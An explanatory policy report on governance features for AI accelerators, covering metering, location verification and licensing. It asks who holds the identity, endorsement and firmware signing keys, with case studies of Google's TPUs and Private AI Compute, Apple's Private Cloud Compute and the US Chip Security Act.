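# Key custody for governance features on AI chips that their designer operates

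## What is a governance feature on an AI chip, and which keys does it depend on?

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, its data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and operates most of them. A governance feature is a function on such a chip, or on equipment beside it, that lets someone check or limit what the chip's operator does with it. The prover is the party whose chips and claims are examined by the verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor, a foreign state or an international body.

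Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attributes the interest in chips to their physical nature. Large training runs need buildings full of hardware that draws a lot of power, states can restrict who buys advanced chips, and a chip's operations can be counted. The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but regulators have no independent technical means of checking the count and rely on what the developer reports.

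*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the idea of building the check into the hardware. It identified export control as the most promising near-term use, since customers abroad can resell or smuggle American chips. Much of the later literature considers the same situation, with a designer in one country, a buyer in another, and a government that wants to know what the buyer is doing.

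Three features recur in the proposals. Usage metering counts how much computation a chip has done and reports the total. Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it holds a valid permission. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add limits on how many chips an operator can wire into one cluster. They also point out that a firmware or driver update could add some of these features to chips that already have the right security hardware.

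### Keys, signatures and the root of trust

The reports from these features travel over networks and through computers that the prover may control, so the verifier can use public-key cryptography to tell real reports from forgeries. A key pair consists of two long, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. With the private key, the owner can compute a signature on a message, which is a string of digits that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

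A device identity key is a private key unique to one chip. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, it is fused into the silicon during manufacturing. A public key alone does not show that its owner is a real chip, because a laptop program imitating a GPU could have one too. An authority, normally the chip's designer, therefore signs a certificate, called an endorsement, stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model. A verifier then needs only the designer's public key to check endorsements, rather than a record of every chip's key.

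The identity key shows which chip is responding, but a verifier also has to know what software the chip is running. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's internal machinery, including its counters and timers, and secure boot determines which firmware may start. When the chip powers on, a small block of circuitry and permanent code runs first. It checks the signature on the next piece of software and refuses to start it if the check fails. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on. The first block is called the root of trust. No earlier layer can check it, so a flaw or hidden exception in it undermines every later check. The private key used to make the signatures is the firmware signing key, and whoever holds it can change how the chip behaves years after delivery.

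Attestation combines these pieces in a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as a way for a device to prove its state to a remote party without revealing more than necessary. The software appears in the statement as a fingerprint, a short number that a standard formula computes from the code. Changing even one character of the code changes the fingerprint. The verifier compares this fingerprint with a reference value, which is the fingerprint of a version it accepts. Cloud customers already rely on such checks to confirm that a rented GPU is genuine and runs Nvidia's own firmware.

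### Usage metering, one report at a time

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much work one chip has done this month. The exchange runs as follows.

1. Before the chip goes into service, its designer signs the endorsement for the chip's public key and passes both to the verifier.
2. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never sent before.
3. The chip reads its internal counter. It bundles the count with the challenge and the fingerprint of its firmware, and signs the bundle with its device identity key. (Commercial chips often use a separate signing key that the identity key vouches for; the logic is the same.)
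4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, and the endorsement against the designer's public key. It now knows that a genuine chip produced the report. The challenge inside shows that the report is fresh and that nobody has replayed last month's.
5. The verifier compares the firmware fingerprint with the reference value. A match means that the chip runs a version whose counting code the verifier has reason to accept.

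O'Gara and colleagues describe the core of this scheme, in which each chip has its own key pair, the public key leaves the chip before any measurement, and later readings are signed. They leave open what the chip should count. Candidates include uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. James Petrie, a researcher in compute security, favours clock cycles because they are easy to track, harder to tamper with than other measures, and a fair proxy for the operations that go into training.

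Each report covers one chip, but legal thresholds apply to a whole training run. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, together they reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about eleven and a half days. If the prover leaves 3,000 of them off the list, the reported total falls to 7 × 10^24, and every signature in the file is still valid. Metering therefore needs a reliable register of which chips exist and which took part in the run, and no single chip can supply that.

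Ansari distinguishes three ways of building the meter. Petrie's design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance of work that runs down as the chip computes. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors, they would take up about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such a small transistor budget leaves room for protection against electrical eavesdropping and voltage attacks. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the accelerator. It is easier to harden, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the constant mediation would slow the chip. The cheapest option reuses the performance counters that GPUs already have for debugging. Firmware can reach these counters,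 so their readings are only as trustworthy as the holder of the firmware signing key. Ansari would accept them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies but would want the enclosed processor for international agreements.

### Location verification by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip that someone may want to hide, because its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. Most proposals instead time the chip's reply to a landmark server, which is a server at a known place. The server sends a fresh challenge, and the chip signs it with its device identity key and replies.

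Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Because the signal must go there and back, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the landmark for each millisecond of round-trip time. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. If the landmark is in Tokyo, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 1,750 kilometres away. Measurements from several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

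The circles are larger than one would like because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 kilometres instead of about 7,500. Precision ranges from about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and the density of the landmarks. A cautious verifier could assume the vacuum speed of 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no radio or satellite link can beat, but the circle in the example would then grow to 1,500 kilometres. Based on trials with real ping data, IAPS expects that honest chips would then often fail to prove that they are close enough, perhaps more than half the time.

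*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) states that a dishonest host can add delay but cannot beat the true travel time. A quick reply therefore shows that something is near the landmark, but a slow one may mean either that the chip is far away or that somebody is stalling. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst whenever the timing cannot rule out a forbidden country. A private fibre line helps a cheat if the verifier has calibrated its distances to ordinary, congested internet routes, because the chip's replies then arrive earlier than the calibration expects. It does not help against the 200-kilometre rule alone.

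Location verification works only if the quick reply came from the right chip. If an owner can read the device identity key and load it onto another device, that device can reply from near Tokyo while the original works elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the scheme needs chips with private keys that their owners cannot read. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise states that location verification needs only a device that can reliably attest to its own identity, and that stronger physical protection of the device's key would make the result much more trustworthy.

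*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a secret key, which someone with physical access might extract with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. In the test, a GPU's processing units race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. In a small sample of 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and 480 runs, the method identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who sped it up by one per cent would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the chip 2,900 kilometres farther away. The method also still needs someone to record the fingerprints before the chips leave the factory, and a trustworthy party to keep the list.

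### Offline licensing

An offline licence is a short signed message that permits one particular chip to do a certain amount of work. It is called offline because the chip can check it without a live connection to the issuer. The chip holds the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the signature, its own identification number and a serial number that stops the operator from reusing an old licence. A meter then counts down the allowance, and when it reaches zero the chip shuts off or slows. In one scheme from the RAND Corporation, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, a similar commercial product, already unlocks processor functions for customers who pay for them.

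The licence key is the private key that signs these messages. Its holder can switch off other people's machines, so the question of who should hold it is political as well as technical.

### How mature the features are

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" if only engineering remains, "requires R&D" if the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept. Where the literature disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating.

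On-chip metering requires R&D. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. For licensing, reporting obligations above a compute threshold are currently deployable, but hardware that enforces a licence requires R&D. Remote disablement, in which someone switches chips off from afar by withholding a licence, also requires R&D, and Ansari calls it politically speculative because states will object to another country holding the switch. Attestation on commercial chips is near-term for governance purposes, but attestation that would withstand a state with physical possession of the chip requires R&D.

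Location verification is the furthest along. A software version is feasible in the near term, though a version with strong tamper resistance in the hardware still requires R&D. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high and gives a timeline of two to four years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about one year is enough. It budgets under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, and notes that a rudimentary version has already worked on the H100.

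Later events have favoured the shorter estimate. *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a December 2026 report in the Vietnamese outlet CafeF that draws on The Register, says Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects each GPU's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with the certificate the chip has carried since manufacture, and sends it to Nvidia's server. US export officials can then compare the chip's location with the one on its export licence. This is a working location check at commercial scale, and Nvidia controls both the identity of the chips and the server that does the checking.

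### Who holds which key

The three features depend on a small set of keys and powers. The table shows the usual arrangement for a chip that its designer sells to other companies.

| Key or power | What its holder can do | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Sign reports as that chip. Anyone who copies the key can imitate the chip from another machine. | The chip alone, if the protection works. The designer arranges how the key gets there. |
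| Endorsement power | Declare which identity keys belong to genuine chips, and so also pass off a false one as genuine. | The chip's designer |
| Firmware signing key | Decide which low-level software runs, and with it how meters, timers and licence checks behave. | The chip's designer |
| Reference values | Decide which firmware versions count as acceptable. | The designer publishes them. A verifier can keep its own list if it can examine the firmware. |
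| Licence key | Grant, limit or withhold permission to compute. | Nobody yet, for governance purposes. CNAS suggests the manufacturer or a regulator. |

Misuse of the firmware signing key can affect the most chips of any of these keys. Someone who steals one device identity key can impersonate one chip, but the holder of the firmware signing key can make every chip of a model miscount while each report still carries a valid signature. The reference value protects against this only if someone other than the signer has examined the firmware that the fingerprint identifies.

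When a chip is sold, its designer and its operator are different companies. A cloud provider that wanted to hide its usage would have to break Nvidia's protections or persuade Nvidia to help, and Nvidia would be risking its export business and its reputation to keep a customer's secret. Nvidia is not neutral, though. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the location requirements of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. Nvidia's trade association had called the same requirements potentially unworkable. Foster adds that Nvidia never put its view in writing, and the company has not confirmed his account. A designer with mixed motives is still a separate party from the operator, with its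 own staff, legal exposure and records that an investigator can demand.

An in-house chip is one that its designer also operates, alone or for the most part. Most of Google's TPUs are in-house chips, and O'Gara and colleagues mention chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as part of the same trend. The designer, the operator and the prover are then one company. It arranges how the device identity keys get into the chips, signs the endorsements and the firmware, and draws up the list of acceptable firmware. It also runs the building, the network and the computers that every report passes through, so its attestation is self-attestation. CNAS mentions that Google already checks remotely that the chips in its data centres are free of tampering, but this check protects Google against intruders, and Google is both the prover and the verifier.

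The usual model of an attacker as an outsider fits poorly when a chip's designer also operates its governance features. Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. Commercial firms at the bottom exploit weak software, better-funded groups measure a chip's power draw to extract its secrets, and states at the top can edit circuits with ion beams. All of them have to break in from outside the chip. For states, Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because it spreads through a whole production run. An in-house designer is a commercial firm, the lowest tier on his scale, but its ordinary work gives it the access needed to insert such a backdoor. Hardened enclosures and unreadable keys do nothing against the designer, because it specified them.

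## Who holds the keys on Google's and other developers' own chips today?

Outsiders who use Google's Private AI Compute already depend on claims about what its TPUs are doing. When a request is too demanding for a phone, the phone sends private material, such as messages, audio or the contents of its screen, to Google's data centres, where Gemini models process it on TPUs. Google promises that nobody but the user, not even Google, can see the data. This is a privacy feature rather than a governance feature, but a regulator checking an in-house chip would face much the same problem. An outsider has to use keys and attestation to find out which software is running on chips that Google designed and operates.

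Google describes its Private AI Compute system in a technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). It also hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review the system, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report the findings in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Together, the two documents cover most of the path from the factory to the phone.

### How the chain of trust works

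The root of trust on the TPU servers is Titan, a security chip that Google designed and installs across its fleet. The servers that relay requests use AMD processors and run the sensitive software in enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it.

1. Servers leave the factory with keys bound to their Titan chips. Google's brief does not name the factory or the people who load the keys.
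2. When a server starts, it produces an attestation of its software, from the first code that anyone can alter up to the operating system.
3. Google's systems compare the attestation with reference values that Google keeps internally. If they match, Borg Prime, the program that schedules every task on Google's network, gives the server a signed token that is valid for a limited time.
4. The server that receives requests from phones, called the frontend, shows its token to Keystore. Keystore is a Google service that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of approved callers. It holds the private key that decrypts what phones send.
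5. The phone's software already contains the matching public key. The phone encrypts its request so that only a system with access to the private key can read it.
6. The frontend passes the request to another server, which chooses a TPU machine to process it. The servers in this part of the chain each create a key pair when they start, and Borg Prime signs a token for the public key after checking the server's attestation. The servers use these tokens to recognise one another and to encrypt the traffic between them.

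Keystore accepts Borg Prime's token as proof that the hardware evidence was checked, without examining that evidence itself. The phone is further removed from the evidence, because it can confirm only that the other end can use the right private key. The two documents differ slightly on that key. Google describes it as a secret that goes to servers once they pass attestation, while Anderson and colleagues explain that it stays in Keystore, which decrypts on the frontend's behalf.

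Two more internal services support the chain. A Google certification authority distributes the root public keys that servers use to check the tokens. A time service keeps the servers' clocks in agreement, which matters because an attacker who could turn back a server's clock might get an expired token accepted.

Google also keeps a public ledger of its software, and it adds each program's digest, or fingerprint, before the program handles any traffic from phones. The ledger is a transparency log, so Google cannot quietly change an old entry. But to learn what a program does, a reader needs the program itself, and preferably its source code.

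Google controls every link on the TPU side. It designs the TPU and the Titan chip, keeps the reference values, issues the tokens and stores the decryption key, and its brief mentions no outside holder for any of these. Google has only partial control over the surrounding servers, where AMD's hardware enforces the isolation.

Google could easily use the same arrangement for a governance report. A TPU server could count its operations, and Borg Prime could vouch for the server that sent the total. Google very probably has the register of chips that metering needs, because a program that schedules every task must track which machines exist and what they are running. Google presumably also knows which building each machine is in. These records are internal, though, so an inspector who received a copy would need another way to check that it was complete.

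### What the NCC Group consultants could check

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, working remotely. They spent 21 days on the overall architecture in April and May 2025. Between June and September they spent 20 days on the cryptography that connects phones, frontend and model servers, and 44 days on other components. The remaining 15 days went on the public summary.

The other components included the frontend's source code, the transparency log, the handling of crash reports, and the rules on which other Google services the system may contact. The contract excluded the AMD-based enclave platform and the phone apps. The consultants also did not review the implementation of ALTS, Google's protocol for encrypting traffic between its own servers. The architecture review covered the TPU platform, but the detailed work concentrated on software and settings and did not examine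 the TPU's circuits or the process that puts keys into Titan.

Anderson and colleagues rated three of their eleven findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. The medium-risk findings were two ways of overloading the system and a way of using a request's timing to guess which user had sent it. Google said that it was fixing the overload problems and that the number of simultaneous users already makes the timing attack difficult.

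Some of the smaller observations are more relevant to governance. One function in the library that sets up connections with phones reported success even if none of the attestation results it received was successful. The consultants thought this would not happen in normal operation, but advised Google to make the function fail if it had verified nothing. The instructions for auditors who want to trace a program in the log back to its source code did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones, so an auditor who followed them could have accepted a program signed with an attacker's key. The consultants also could not tell whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security.

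At several points the consultants had to rely on what Google told or showed them. They lacked permission to look at crash data, so Google crashed three running programs over a shared screen and showed that no copy of the programs' memory appeared. According to Google's documentation, only those three programs handle raw user data, but the consultants could not feasibly confirm this. They looked only briefly through the more than 370 connections to other Google services because there were so many, and some links to the technical definitions were broken. The rules for these connections would not stop a malicious program, since it could ignore them.

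An auditor needed internal access to Google's systems to check whether the running software matched the log. Anderson and colleagues conclude that, in effect, only Google and the auditors it admits could establish whether anyone had compromised the system. A regulator with legal powers could demand access, but it would still be using Google's tools to examine Google's records. The audit's 100 person-days also covered only one service at one time. Metering a developer's training runs would require checks on far more machines, repeated after each software change.

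### What Google can still do as a whole organisation

Anderson and colleagues judge that the system protects users well against rogue employees. An administrator who abused access to any number of internal servers should still be unable to read user data, because Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware each have their own management procedures, and no single insider can subvert any of them enough to get at the data.

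They reach a different conclusion about the company, which is that user data stays protected "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. Google could, for example, make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified frontend that sends a copy of the data elsewhere. Keystore would accept the tokens and decrypt as usual, and the phone would not detect the change. In a metering scheme, the equivalent would be a modified counting program with a genuine token.

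The consultants do not blame Google for this and know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that it failed to adopt. A chip has to read the data it processes, so its designer can always add a hidden channel that sends the data out. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, would avoid the problem in theory, but it is many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models. Splitting the work among several companies so that none of them sees the whole is practical for small jobs such as producing a digital signature, but not for running a modern AI model, which takes millions to billions of times more computation.

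This argument is about secrecy and does not fully apply to governance. A copied message may leave no trace outside the company, but a large training run uses electricity and occupies buildings. A regulator who wants to know how much a chip computed may therefore find evidence without relying on the chip's designer. The designer still has the same power over the chip's own report, whether the concern is secrecy or governance.

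One protection in Private AI Compute does work against Google as a whole. Requests reach Google through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, two internet infrastructure companies. The relay operator knows who is sending a request but cannot read it, while Google can read the request but doesn't receive the sender's network address. This protection fails if the operator cooperates with Google. Anderson and colleagues point out that such cooperation would breach the operator's contract, but that contract is with Google, so it would be a weak restraint if Google were the one asking. Both companies would still risk their reputations. The protection depends on another company running the relays, whereas Google itself performs every step in vouching for the TPUs.

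### Outside inspection since the first release

In November 2025, Google promised that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers. The experts could then confirm that the evidence included only programs that Google had endorsed for this service and that third parties could examine. Google said the reason was the threat of an undetectable change to the system.

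On 23 September 2026, Google DeepMind announced server-side memory for Private AI Compute in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google has also published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to verify that the software is authentic before they send personal data, and Google has invited privacy specialists to review the design and verification protocols.

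This is progress on the software record and on audits. The specific promise was that experts could inspect evidence from running servers, but Help Net Security does not report that they now can, and the question remains open. Even if they could, they would be comparing the evidence with Google's list of endorsed programs, and the evidence would come from hardware whose keys Google arranged. Inspection would therefore make a software change much harder to hide, but it would not expose a change to the hardware.

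The planned memory feature would put one kind of key outside Google. The service currently keeps nothing after a task ends. With the feature, it would keep a user's information in encrypted storage that only keys on the user's own devices can unlock, so Google could not read the stored copy without the user's key. When a model needs the information, an enclave would temporarily decrypt it, process the request and encrypt the result again. During processing, the readable information would be inside Google's systems, and the user would rely on the same chain of attestation as before. Outside key holders for governance features would face the same limit, because they can control when a chip receives a key but not what the chip does with it afterwards.

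### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Like Google, Apple started by running its own chips in its own data centres. It did so for Private Cloud Compute, a cloud service introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests from its devices. Apple dealt with its double role as designer and operator mainly by publishing software. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a policy of releasing every binary (the finished program that the servers run), whereas Google's first release published digests. Apple also supplies research tools and gives security researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, through the programme that pays them for finding flaws.

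Apple devices accept only server software that Apple has signed. Apple could therefore sign a harmful version, but if it keeps to its policy, it would have to do so publicly, and researchers could reverse-engineer the software. Researchers still have to trust the Apple chips that the software runs on.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where Nvidia supplies the GPUs, Intel the main processors and Google the Titan chips. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the project, including open-source software for the host machines that Apple and Google wrote together so that outsiders could inspect it.

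| | Private AI Compute | Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of the accelerators | Google | Nvidia |
| Operator of the data centre | Google | Google |
| Who approves the software | Google | Apple |
| Root of trust | Google's Titan on the TPU servers, AMD's hardware on the surrounding ones | At least two, from independent vendors, for components that could leak user data |
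| Public record of the software | A ledger of digests, with a fuller record reported in September 2026 | Apple has promised to publish all binaries |
| Record of the hardware | None in the 2025 brief | An append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet |

The most important change is the requirement for two roots of trust. If a server's software could leak user data, its attestation has to rest on hardware from two unrelated companies, so a false report would require each company to fail or cooperate. Google designed Titan and runs the data center, but it could not produce a false report with Titan alone.

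Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes its Blackwell GPUs, the kind this service uses, which carry a fused-in signing key as the H100 does. Nvidia's own attestation service checks the GPU's signed report, along with evidence from the main processor. Nvidia is still judging its own chips, but in a Google data centre Apple's customers would worry about Google's conduct, not Nvidia's.

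Apple's hardware ledger is meant to stop supply-chain attacks, in which somebody slips in an altered machine. Usage metering needs a similar register, but Apple's task is easier because it only has to keep bad machines out of its fleet. A genuine server that is missing from the ledger does no harm, since no phone will send it data. A regulator, however, would worry about machines that a developer leaves off the list. Copying Apple's ledger would give the regulator a reliable record of the machines that a company declared, but no evidence about any others.

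Apple also had bargaining power because it could offer Google business, and it had its own customers to protect. Google helped build what Apple wanted. Apple acknowledged in June that the full set of protections would arrive only gradually during a summer preview, so the announcement describes a design that does not yet have a full operating record. A regulator examining Google's own training runs would need a law or treaty to get comparable concessions. Those runs would also use TPUs, for which there is no separate chip company like Nvidia to provide a second check.

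*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Intel's attestation service can now verify Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product in which several organisations pool data without showing it to each other or to Google. Intel's service checks the environment before anyone releases encryption keys to it, so the decision no longer rests with the cloud provider. The accelerators mentioned are Nvidia GPUs, but the example still matters for TPUs because it shows that Google can run a commercial service in which another company decides whether an attestation is good enough.

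### AMD's role in the first confidential cloud TPU

In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which combines its existing TPU 8t training chip with AMD host processors that prepare data for the accelerators, coordinate their work and manage communication with them. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, calls it the first use of hardware-enforced confidential computing on cloud TPUs. But Private AI Compute, which Google described as a hardened platform with properties comparable to an ordinary enclave, had already run on protected TPUs for a year. The likely explanation is that Private AI Compute served Google's own products, whereas customers can rent the 8tx for their own work.

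The AMD processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, so another company's chip controls whether Google's accelerator can directly access the customer's data. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google passed over its own Axion processor because its existing confidential-computing products, which auditors have already examined, all run on AMD and Intel hardware. Google has not explained the choice. Its security staff had also reviewed the firmware in AMD's security processor in depth, and a verifier would want the same kind of access to Google's own firmware.

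The AMD processor is a weaker safeguard than Apple's two roots of trust. It can reject a TPU whose identity fails the check, but that identity almost certainly comes from Google or a supplier Google appoints. TechRadar adds that important security details remain unpublished. For metering, an AMD host could at least provide a second record of the work it sent to the accelerators. It could not observe the arithmetic inside them, and Google could use other hosts for its own training runs.

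### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Some TPUs will also soon run outside Google's data centres. TechRadar, citing the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, reports that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, and that Oracle has said it will offer TPUs on its cloud. Neither plan includes a number of chips, so the share of TPUs that outsiders will run is unknown. Because both plans are recent, most TPUs should remain in-house for now.

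When Oracle operates TPUs, the operator and the designer are again different companies, and Google has the same position that Nvidia has with its customers. Attestation lets the owner of an AI model check the chips before running the model in someone else's data center. Lohmeyer argues that the technology reduces the risk that the people who physically run a site will reach sensitive data. The customer still depends on Google as the chip's designer.

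Outside operators could still help a verifier. Oracle will have its own power and billing records for the TPUs it runs, and it could hand over a chip for examination without Google choosing which one. An inspector's findings about that chip's hardware would also apply to the chips in Google's own data centers if they came from the same production run, but findings about its firmware would not, since Google could load a different version on the chips it keeps.

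### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Google's brief and the NCC Group review cover only Google's systems, so they do not establish who loads the identity keys or signs the firmware for Amazon's, Microsoft's, Meta's or OpenAI's accelerators. The answer may differ by company. Each of the four could hold every key, as Google does, to the extent that it both designs and runs its chips.

The Google and Apple cases raise questions that a verifier would have to ask each company, including whether it publishes its programs or only their digests, and whether an auditor can check a running server without an internal login. The most important question is whether any other company's hardware attests to the accelerator. For Google's TPUs, the only such check published so far is in one product, where an AMD processor checks an identity from outside the TPU.

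## Do current laws ask for such features on chips that a developer keeps for itself?

Google and Apple chose who would hold the keys to their cloud services. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), the American bill that comes closest to requiring a governance feature, would leave that choice to Google for most TPUs. The bill aims to keep American AI chips from reaching China and other restricted countries, so its requirements apply only when a chip goes abroad.

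### What the Chip Security Act would require

The first version of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025 and posted on the House Select Committee on China's website, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill and approved the substitute 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

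Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the bill, offered a later text for the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026, published as Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" whenever someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether the chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names. Four kinds would qualify:

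- periodic audits or stock-takes at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company with its headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another body that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- location verification by signal delay, through "a trusted landmark server";
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

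In the second option, an attestation is a company's formal statement about its stock of chips, not a message that a chip signs. Commerce could accept it only after determining that the company verifiably certifies that it has continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that inspections might never happen, because Commerce would choose among the options. If they did, "periodic" visits would give a dishonest owner time to prepare, so Rehman argues for random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point about wording is sound. The committee's version also required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas Huizenga's June text requires them only as far as they fit Commerce's own recommendations to Congress.

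The bill covers chips in certain export control classes, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, and functionally equivalent products. These classes depend on a chip's performance, not on who designed it, so Google's recent TPUs very probably qualify. The bill excludes ordinary processors, network switch chips, and anything not designed or marketed for data centres.

If Congress enacted the June text in December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms by about July 2027 and issue its final rule by the end of that year. It would review possible improvements by the end of 2028, and could take up to two more years to require them. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30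 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Chips that stay in the United States

Huizenga's text lists things that the bill does not direct Commerce to do, including applying any requirement to covered chips in the United States. Commerce would keep any powers it has under other laws, but this bill would not require it to look at a domestic fleet. How the bill would apply to Google's TPUs depends on where they are and who runs them.

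| Where the TPU is | Does the duty apply? | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centre in the United States | No | Nothing is required |
| Google's own data centre abroad | Yes, if the TPU is in a covered class | Google's own statement that its chips are accounted for, if Commerce accepts its controls |
| A customer's data centre abroad | Yes, on the same condition | A site audit, a location check or, for an American operator such as Oracle, the operator's own statement |

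The second row is the closest the bill comes to covering an in-house chip, and there it would let the prover vouch for itself. This makes some sense for preventing smuggling, because Google has little reason to let its own TPUs be diverted to China. But it would be a poor basis for checking how much Google computes, because an accurate inventory of the chips in Finland or Singapore doesn't show what they did that month.

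The bill does not require metering or direct Commerce to require anything that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a block on use outside a permitted area. The provision on hindering a chip's functions would also apply to offline licensing.

Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip sent abroad, including its location and current user, and could require designers, manufacturers and sellers to supply the information. This power would be useful to a verifier because metering needs such a register, but the register would omit chips in the American data centres where a developer might do most of its training.

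### Keys in the bill

Huizenga's text does not mention cryptographic keys. It refers to "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms" but does not specify who signs the firmware, who endorses a chip's identity or who keeps the reference values. It also does not specify who would run the landmark server or who must trust it.

The bill's silence on custody would in practice favour the designer. The bill does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the first checks would probably rely on identity keys already inside the chips and on firmware that the designer signs. Nvidia would control the keys and the signing for its GPUs, and Google would do so for its TPUs. Commerce could address custody in the detailed rules, and its power to demand "essential information" about a security mechanism might cover how a designer loads and protects keys,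 but it would not have to take either step.

Under the bill, the final rule could require companies to report attempts to disable or fake a mechanism, and Commerce would have to estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism at scale. These provisions are suited to a smuggler who has a chip and wants to fool its designer. A designer can change its own firmware without tampering in that sense.

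Commerce would also have few people for the work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff and cost $12 million in total through 2031. Those ten people would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Examining a chip designer's key-loading process would take different skills and much more time.

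### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

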